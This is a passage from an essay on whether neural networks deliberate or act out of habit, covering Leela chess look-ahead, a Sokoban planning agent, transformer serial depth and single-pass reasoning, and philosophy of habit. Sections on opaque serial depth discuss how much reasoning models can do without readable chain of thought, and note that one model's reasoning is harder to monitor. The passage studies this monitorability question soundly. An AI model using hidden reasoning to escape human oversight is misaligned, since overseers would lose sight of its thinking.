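Miłosz and colleagues blame the difference between puzzle positions and positions from the network's own games. Every puzzle has a winning line, but most positions in a real game call for a quieter move. A network trained only on puzzles has presumably learned to play as if there is always a winning line. This is the usual weakness of amortised policies. It also makes puzzle scores, which much of the research on these networks relies on, a poor substitute for results in whole games.

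### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a Leela network uses future moves to choose its current one. They studied the network's policy alone, without the engine's search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

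The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6. (Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the rook's move is the third.)

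The first experiment tested this by activation patching, which transplants part of the network's internal state from one run to another:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that alters Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network.
2. Run Leela on the changed position and save its internal numbers.
3. Run Leela on the original position, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with the saved ones.
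4. Measure how much less Leela favours the correct move.

The measure is the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

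The order in which squares become important across the layers also fits look-ahead. The changed square matters most in the early layers, the third move's square becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's square matters most in the late layers. Information about the future move seems to reach the present one partway through the network.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for the route this information takes. One attention head in the twelfth layer often links the square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers set this connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 connections between squares unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Removing all of the other connections instead had a much smaller effect.

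Other heads link each square to those that a particular piece (a knight, bishop or rook) could reach from it. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. In the example, this should hide the fact that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where play continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

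The third experiment used a probe, a small separate model that learns to read information from a network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. The other two experiments changed Leela's choices by interfering with the same information, so the three together are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles.

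### A line of play or a comparison

Looking ahead along one line of play is not deliberation, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) builds on their work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position. If Leela compares these sequences before producing its output, it is deliberating in the sense used here, though only within its fifteen layers.

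A sceptic can still explain much of this as the recognition of long patterns. A network that recognised "give up a knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4" as a single pattern would also need information from h4. The piece-movement heads are some evidence against this explanation, because they follow rook moves anywhere on the board and could work out the effect of a rook on h4 in an unfamiliar position. But a pattern detector could use the same heads. Unfamiliar combinations would be a better test than the Lichess puzzles, which come from ordinary play.

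The choice of puzzles limits the evidence that Leela looks ahead. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and how often it does so in an ordinary game is unknown.

### An agent that gains from waiting

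Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. Whether a first push is good therefore depends on what has to happen later, as with the row of switches that an agent could set only once.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Unlike Leela, the network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its results in between. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

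The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had only 160 parameters and read the network's activations for that square alone. These probes were far more accurate than probes that read the board directly. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets.

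The network built the paths over several runs of its layers, extending some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, it first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box was to go to which target. These changes look like evaluations of a plan, but this is the least secure part of the evidence because the examples were selected.

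Predicting an agent's moves doesn't prove that it plans them, since habits are predictable too. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the agent's supposed plans to see whether its behaviour would follow. They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They then added numbers to its internal state that stood for "never step here" on the short route and for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. Doing the same for a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81% of trials. Adding random numbers of similar size worked much less often.

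In a further test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which allowed fifteen more runs of its layers while the board stayed the same. Over those runs, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately, so its internal plan was getting closer to what it eventually did. The extra time also helped it solve levels that it otherwise failed. During training, this benefit became reliable only once the probes could decode the plans well.

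This is the clearest evidence of hidden deliberation in any of these networks. Waiting in an unchanged situation can improve an agent's plan, but not a stored response. The network keeps working on its own intermediate results, as a person does in long multiplication. If it evaluates alternative routes, as the examples suggest, it deliberates, even though nobody programmed a search. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

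Without the search that engineers normally attach to it, Leela can't use extra time to choose a move. A forward pass always ends after the fifteenth layer, and a second pass over the same position would give the same answer.

### Solved and then overridden

The network may play a different move even when look-ahead finds the right one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they later revised, examined the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. At each layer, they read out the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. The network played at a rating of 1082 when read out after eleven layers, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen.

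In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle or late layer but not in its final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using much the same filters as the earlier study. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution once it was given the first move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

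Some of these might have been lucky guesses, since a network that changes its preferred move from layer to layer has several chances to pick the right one. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers, and removing the single connection in the twelfth layer again reduced the odds of the correct move. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In at least a large share of these positions, then, the network was looking ahead correctly but its output didn't follow the line it had found.

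The moves themselves suggest a reason. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers measured this tendency with handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which score features of a position such as the safety of the king. For each layer they calculated

Σ π(m) × Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, Δc(m) is how much that move changes the feature c, and Σ adds up over all legal moves. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

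If this preference causes the mistakes, weakening it should restore the correct solutions. The researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers just before the last layer, in a direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They derived this direction from ordinary play, not from puzzles. With this adjustment, known as steering, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

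However, steering did more than uncover solutions already present in the network. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that the network had never got right at any layer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps because so many puzzles depend on a sacrifice. Random adjustments helped much less, so the direction of the adjustment matters.

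Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on these positions, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the solution, so they ruled out the explanation that it had been trained to prefer the quiet move there. The network presumably learned from millions of ordinary games that safe moves are usually better than sacrifices, and it applies that preference even where its own look-ahead has found an exception.

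The failure is therefore a conflict between a solution worked out for the position on the board and a general preference that is usually right, both learned in the same training. The preference can't simply be a defect, since the last layer, where most of the overriding happens, also adds about 600 rating points. Leela's preference acts last, so nothing can correct it, whereas in the key-pressing experiment with people the old habit came first and a slower process could correct it.

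Leela has a second output that estimates who is winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose, so comparing the two would often have been enough to correct the mistake. The full engine uses this estimate in its search and recovers the forgotten solutions if it has enough time.

The self-play experiments of Miłosz and colleagues are consistent with this, though they used a different Leela network. At 71% of the positions where the original network went wrong, the correct move was its second choice. Practice without search mostly turned such near misses into first choices. After practice, the network chose about 41% of the missed solutions that it had originally given a probability above 30%, and none of the 390 that it had given less than 5%.

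### What would make a chess network habitual

These networks resemble habits in that training shapes their responses in advance and a position triggers those responses immediately. A stricter test of the resemblance is outcome devaluation, which in chess would mean making winning undesirable.

If a programmer reversed Stockfish's evaluation of positions, its search would start choosing losing moves on the next turn. Leela's policy would keep playing good moves, because it outputs only a preference among moves and its input doesn't include the player's goal. Since it would need new training to choose losing moves, the policy is habitual by this standard, however far it looks ahead.

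The network that estimates a winning chance for each move can adapt to some new goals without retraining. If it chose the move with the lowest estimate instead of the highest, it would immediately play terrible moves. But its estimates would be nearly useless for keeping both queens on the board as long as possible, whereas a chess engine that searches would need only a new way of scoring positions.

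The Sokoban agent can adapt its plans but probably not its goal. Bush and colleagues give examples of it forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. But it would presumably keep pushing boxes onto targets even if that stopped being worthwhile, because reward shaped its network during training and the agent doesn't consult it when acting. A network can therefore deliberate about how to reach a goal that it pursues out of habit.

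## Language models that answer without writing out their reasoning

Leela's look-ahead has to fit into fifteen layers because a forward pass can't go back to the start. Language models have the same kind of limit each time they produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that answers a question immediately has to find the answer in one pass, or a handful if the answer is several tokens long. Writing out its reasoning first gives the model another pass for every token it writes.

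### Why the steps run out

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text so far, and each layer revises those lists. To revise a token's list, a layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. Within a pass, layer 21 can use what layer 20 computes, but layer 19 can't. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 successive rounds of work in a pass. A longer question adds more parallel work to each round but doesn't add rounds.

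Writing tokens gets around this limit, because each token the model produces is fed back in as input to the next pass. A 60-layer model that writes 200 tokens before its answer can send a result through 12,000 layers in succession. Each token carries little information between passes, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. But intermediate results can be small, like the carried 2 in long multiplication, and the written tokens store them as paper does for a person working by hand.

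Some tasks need those extra rounds much more than others. Suppose five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps:

1. Swap places 1 and 2, which gives B A C D E.
2. Swap places 2 and 3, which gives B C A D E.
3. Swap places 1 and 3, which gives A C B D E.
4. Swap places 3 and 5, which gives A C E D B.
5. Swap places 2 and 4, which gives A D E C B.

The order of the swaps matters. If the second came before the first, the row after two swaps would be C A B D E. Working out which side of a coin faces up after twenty turns is easier, because only the number of turns matters and a network can count them all at once.

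A model that writes down the row of cards after each swap only has to do one swap at a time. If it doesn't write out these steps, it has to work through all the swaps within its layers. A shortcut is to combine the swaps in pairs (the first two together move the first card to third place), then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps, because 2⁷ = 128. A longer list needs more rounds, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

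### What the proofs rule out

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is such a circuit, however it was trained, so it can't exceed the ceiling.

Three results follow. If someone replaces a model's finished chain with anything that ignores its content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, the model's accuracy drops to the ceiling or below. No shallow computation can forge the chain either. If η is the average distance between the forged chains and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

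accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η.

If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, η is at least 0.7. Lastly, the model needs only one more pass to read the answer off a finished chain, so the chain must contain the whole long sequence of steps.

The theorems assume that a model has a fixed number of layers and stores numbers with limited precision. To establish the performance limit for rearranging five cards, He and colleagues also assume a standard but unproven conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can do. If the conjecture holds, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can do no better than guess on long enough lists.

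The researchers tested this with small transformers and the 60 rearrangements of five things that an even number of swaps can produce. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Models that learned to write the running result were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that wrote only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing.

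Models that didn't write out their reasoning could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Eight layers can't apply 110 rearrangements one after another, so those networks must have been combining them, much as in the pairing shortcut. Such shortcuts also make the theorems less informative about large models than they seem. A list of a million swaps takes only 20 rounds of pairing, which a network with a hundred layers might be able to carry out. The proofs show that the network must fail once the list is long enough, but not how long that is.

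Real models fail much sooner. He and colleagues gave the task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On lists of four, the largest was right 62% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, and no model was right more than 3% of the time without doing so. Without written reasoning, the models did just as badly on two easier sets of rearrangements, for which a fixed-depth circuit can get every answer right, so the fixed-depth limit can't explain those failures. Presumably training had never taught them to do this kind of task in one pass.

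On competition mathematics, erasing the written chain of reasoning lowered four open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences lowered them by at most 4.5. The researchers shuffled the chain after it was complete, so the model only had to find the sentence with the answer. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant.

### Counting the steps in a pass

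Layers are a crude unit because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A system's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of these operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding up 4,096 numbers has a depth of 12, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains.

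For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers found depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. With the longest text it accepts, 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the second term is 340. Doubling the text adds just 20. These are upper bounds, as a cleverer arrangement might do the same work in fewer steps. And 11,662 sums and products one after another is a good deal less reasoning than it sounds, since a single layer uses up well over a hundred of them.

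Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network (how many numbers it keeps per token) and S the length of the text. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width adds 400, and doubling the layers adds 8,600. Developers have mostly made models larger without making them much deeper, and Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models. None of those that reason in text goes above 17,000.

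Other designs could change this quickly. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back in as input, in place of a written token. With a thousand such steps, the 100-layer network described above would reach a depth of 8.6 million without writing anything a person could read.

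Outsiders can't easily tell whether the strongest current models do anything like this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, so the actual depth remains unknown. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They add that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. They say the cause is unclear, but greater depth might be part of it.

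### Three minutes of human work

A model's depth limits what it could do in one pass. To find out what models actually do, researchers have to stop them from writing anything but the answer. Gould, Ward and colleagues did this for *Think Fast* (2026), with 14 models and more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They express the results as a time horizon, which is the time a person takes to answer questions that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was roughly three minutes. The horizon has doubled about once a year, and at that rate it would take more than four years to reach an hour.

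Most of the human times are presumably estimates, since probably nobody has timed people on 30,000 questions. If every estimate were double the actual time, the true horizon would be a minute and a half. The doubling time wouldn't change, because the same error would affect every model.

Three minutes of human work can also include steps that don't have to be done one after another. A person multiplying two four-digit numbers works out sixteen single-digit products one at a time. A network can compute all sixteen at once and then only has to add them, and in theory a circuit of fixed depth can do the whole multiplication. A calculation like ((7 + 5) × 3 − 4) × 2 gives the network less opportunity to work in parallel, since each operation needs the result of the one before.

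Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on both kinds of problem, with five to seven nested operations in the second kind. They also tried putting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain any reasoning that a reader would recognise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

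| Model | Nested sums | Nested sums with filler | Four-digit multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

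Most of these models did better at multiplication, and Kimi and Qwen did much better, as one would expect if successive steps are the bottleneck. GPT-5.5 is the striking exception, but its score should be treated with caution. The researchers couldn't start the answer for the models marked with an asterisk, as they did for the others, and they warn that this may have biased which answers they counted. They also couldn't control how each company ran its model. Qwen3.5 scored 90.6% at multiplication when they ran it themselves. They advise against using the figures to rank models, and the jump from 23% to nearly 100% between two versions of GPT-5 is so large that the newer model may not have answered immediately.

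Filler gives a model more positions to calculate in, but no more layers, so it doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence. It can still help when useful work can be done in parallel. Extra calculation doesn't account for all of the benefit, though. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in one model from using anything earlier in the text, including the question, some of the improvement in multiplication remained.

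A comparable test of GPT-6 Astra would be useful, but the available evidence is only a count of how much it writes. On the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), Astra was the strongest of ten models and used an average of 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%. Across the ten, models that wrote less tended to do better. Astra may be doing more in each pass, or it may just be writing fewer unnecessary words. Writing 319 tokens takes 319 passes, so this count doesn't measure what Astra can do in a single pass.

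### Where a chain makes a difference

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares short answers with written reasoning on five standard tests, using three small open models from 2024. Writing out the reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, and between 0 and 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly require knowledge. On the test of writing computer code, the largest model gained 23.2 points, while the smallest lost 28.7. Kurtulush has no explanation for the loss.

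On the school mathematics problems, accuracy without written reasoning fell as the number of steps rose. The largest model solved 54% of the one-step problems and 18% of those with four to six steps. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 98% and 92%. Memorised answers can't explain the advantage of written reasoning, because it was about as large when the problems had new names and numbers.

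The multiple-choice results are less informative. The models may have seen those questions in training, and on one of the two tests they already got 82 to 95% right without a chain, which left little room to improve. On most of the tests the models could write up to 32 tokens for a short answer, so those answers weren't strictly single passes. A chain also gives a model both more computation and a place to store intermediate results, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Even so, the pattern fits the theory, because recalling that Paris is the capital of France takes hardly any successive steps and a chain has nothing to add.

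### Joining two facts

Questions that combine facts fall between recall and calculation. An example is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call the age the "bridge" because a model that works in steps has to find it before it can look up the element.

Language models that know two facts often can't combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that require combining facts without writing out the steps, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of those with two linked facts and 34% of those with three. Every model he tried was close to chance with four. GPT-4 had correctly answered under 10% of the two-fact questions, so this is real progress, but it has been slow compared with what the same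 models can do when they write out their reasoning.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research which found that a model often retrieves the bridge, but its higher layers then don't use it. A likely reason is that "86" appears only after the layers that can look up element 86. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying the internal numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one, which in effect gave the model a second run through the layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The researchers tried many combinations of layers for each question, so some of those successes may be luck.

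A model can also get the right answer without using the bridge (Texas). If "the capital of the state containing Dallas" appears often enough in training, the model could link the phrase directly to "Austin". *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether models go through the steps internally or store the combined relation. Which they do probably varies by question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) finds signs of the intermediate result inside the network for some questions but not for others.

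In at least one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku has been shown to use an intermediate step without writing it out. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identifies Texas internally and uses that to answer "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found internal features, patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that represented Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This wouldn't have happened if the model had relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

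### Addition in pieces

The same sort of examination shows that models do sums in one pass using methods that don't look much like those taught in school. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models, most with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that they used neither a proper algorithm nor memorised sums. They found a small set of neurons that each followed a simple rule. One might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180 by making every number in that range a more likely output, while another does the same for numbers that end in 8. No single neuron determines the answer, but more of them raise the likelihood of the right number than of any other. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

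Those models are now old, and the sums used small numbers. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the better models in Baherwani and colleagues' test correctly multiplied well over 90% of the pairs they were given. A few rough rules per answer would hardly be enough to reach that accuracy.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other uses only the last digits and a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, include only one that ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. This method needs no carrying, and it suits a network that can do many calculations at once but few in sequence.

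The last-digit rule was also active in text with no obvious connection to addition. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959, it helped the model predict the year, 1995. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't carry over to a citation. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's writing, and had separately learned to do it through training.

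In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models, nearly the same ones as Nikankin and colleagues, and found that they represent numbers partly as positions on dials of different sizes. On a dial with ten marks, each mark is 36 degrees from the next, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A neuron that favours numbers ending in 5 may therefore be detecting one position on a dial that works for every pair of digits, even though it looks like an isolated rule of thumb when examined alone.

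"Heuristic" and "algorithm" may describe the same network at different levels of detail. The addition isn't deliberate under either description, since the model doesn't consider 85 and 95 as options and compare where they lead.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model writing rhyming verse has reason to plan ahead, because the early words of a line can make it hard to end on a rhyme that makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write the next one, which ended in "starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to choose words as it went along and look for a rhyme only at the end.

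The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", though this didn't rhyme. In a larger set of poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The planned word therefore shaped the whole line.

The model forms this plan in the pass at the end of the first line, and later passes can use it because they have access to the internal numbers for earlier tokens. But the plan can't keep developing from pass to pass, as written reasoning can, because each layer only has access to results from lower layers. Someone who reads only the text can't see the plan until the rhyme appears.

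Later in 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and found that it improvised its rhymes, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it. They also found that when the model wrote code, it planned on some problems and improvised on very similar ones.

### Habit or hidden deliberation

The rhyme is the best candidate for deliberation in a model that isn't writing out its reasoning. The model clearly looks ahead, because the word planned for the end of the line affects the words before it. The network also held two options, "rabbit" and "habit", when the choice was made, but nobody has shown that the model compared them. It may have worked out roughly how a line ending in each word would go and taken the better one. Or "rabbit" may just have had the stronger signal, like the highest-ranked of Minsky's matching rules. Suppressing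 "rabbit" would lead the model to choose "habit" in either case.

A better test would make one option worse only because the line leading to it is harder to write. For example, the model could be told to write the second line without the letter S. A word that rhymes well but is hard to reach under that rule should then stop being the top candidate before the line begins. If it remained the top candidate and the line turned out badly, the choice was probably closer to a habit.

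Outcome devaluation is a less useful test for language models than for animals or chess networks, because a language model's goal is often in its prompt. A model told "give me the wrong answer" can usually change its response at once, but it could also pass the test by using a stored response to a question combined with a request for a wrong answer.

If models do deliberate within a single pass, they can weigh many options in parallel because the network is wide, but they can't follow any of them very far. A model might easily choose among twenty rhymes but be unable to work out where a single card ends up after a few hundred swaps, even though the card task involves no choice between options.

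## Whether habits alone can explain an intelligent agent

An intelligent agent has to do many kinds of things and cope when they interfere with one another, whereas a rat pressing a lever or a chess network does only one kind of thing. Whether habits alone could explain such an agent depends partly on what counts as a habit, which philosophers have disagreed about for a century.

### Drill and training

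In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished mere habit, in which each performance copies the last, from intelligent practice, in which each performance alters the next because the agent is still learning. A recruit learns by drill to shoulder his rifle, and can eventually do it half asleep. To shoot well or read a map, he needs training, which develops his own judgement through criticism and examples. Ryle's model of intelligent practice is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests his footing, stays ready for emergencies and keeps any trick that works.

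Ryle adds that a habit such as smoking shows itself in more or less one kind of action, while a skill shows itself in indefinitely many. An observer can therefore check for skill by seeing how someone performs when conditions change. A soldier who hits the bull's eye once may be lucky. If he still gets close when the wind rises and the target moves, and can tell his neighbour what allowance to make, he is a marksman, whether or not he deliberated before the first shot.

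However, learning and variety don't always go together. A chess network that has finished training finds good moves in a huge range of positions but doesn't learn from the games it plays. A rat in its first hour at a lever learns from every press, but it does nothing except press the lever. Neither feature shows that an agent deliberates, since a marksman can correct his aim without comparing options.

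### The regress

Ryle's target was the belief that every intelligent act has two parts, considering what to do and then doing it. He argued that this leads to an endless regress. Applied to deliberation, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent has first deliberated about it intelligently.
2. Deliberating is itself something an agent does, and can do intelligently or stupidly.
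3. To deliberate intelligently, the agent must therefore first have deliberated intelligently about how to deliberate.
4. That earlier deliberation needs a still earlier one, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series before acting, so nobody ever acts intelligently.
6. But people sometimes do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Beth at the station exit shows why it is plausible. She compares two routes and ignores everything else she knows, including how to make soup. Ryle asks why a hero about to rescue a drowning man doesn't find himself thinking of a recipe. If Beth had to deliberate about what to leave out, she would never reach the bus times. A similar problem arises after deliberation. A general who accepts every principle in Clausewitz still has to see how they apply to the hill in front of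 him, and adding another principle won't solve that. In an earlier paper, Ryle compared the problem to borrowing, which would be impossible if nobody had any money.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualist view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. *Against Intellectualism* quotes their summary of Ryle's argument, in which the regress arises only if every use of such knowledge requires a separate act of contemplating a proposition. Stanley and Williamson deny that it does. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without thinking about it. Because she performs no separate act of contemplation, the regress does not start.

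This reply may save their theory of knowledge, but it gives up the claim that intelligent acts always need prior deliberation, since it allows knowledge to guide a hand to a doorknob without anyone considering that knowledge. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that the reply also leaves the original question unanswered, because something still has to apply the right knowledge at the right moment. If a mechanism does this, she asks what the knowledge adds to the explanation.

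Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that the first premise also cannot be rescued by saying that Anna's left turn is intelligent because she deliberated about it years ago, or because she could deliberate if asked. Deliberation is a voluntary activity, and people do voluntary things for reasons. If acting for a reason always depended on some deliberation, past, present or merely possible, then that deliberation would depend on more deliberation. People must therefore be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary. Arpaly and Schroeder think that such processes are very common, and that deliberation is a valuable tool that people need only some of the time.

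The regress shows that some intelligent acts happen without prior deliberation, but it doesn't show that all of them could, which a habit-only theory requires. Whatever stops the regress also need not be a habit. It could be inborn, or it could be what Ryle calls a skill, which he would not have counted as a habit.

### Habits that bend

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea of habit that Ryle later relied on. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he wrote that repetition is "in no sense the essence of habit". For Dewey, a habit is a sensitivity to certain kinds of situation, and acquiring more habits lets a person see more possibilities. The paths across a campus all look alike to a new student, but after a year of going to the library, the café and the bus stop, she sees where each one leads. Habit can also pick one of the possibilities. A cautious driver about to turn across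 the traffic may know that she could speed up and get through before an oncoming car, but she brakes without weighing the two options.

In *Habits in Action*, Pollard (2002) defines habitual action as behaviour that is repeated, automatic (done without deliberation or trying) and under the agent's control. A heartbeat isn't a habitual action because nobody can decide to skip a beat, whereas someone who always reaches for her keys on the same hook can stop herself. A British driver who keeps driving on the left after leaving the ferry at Calais is therefore to blame for it, even if he does it out of habit. Pollard concludes that habitual actions can be rational even when people don't perform them for reasons.

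In *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, Huffermann (2024) argues that no action is an exact copy of an earlier one. His main evidence is a 1930 study in which the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded professional blacksmiths striking a chisel. The hammer followed much the same path each time, but the angles of the smiths' joints varied a good deal from blow to blow.

The joints must have been compensating for one another. A simpler case is two fingers that have to press with a combined force of 10 units. They can do it as 4 + 6, 5 + 5 or 7 + 3. If a and b are the two forces, the variance of the total is

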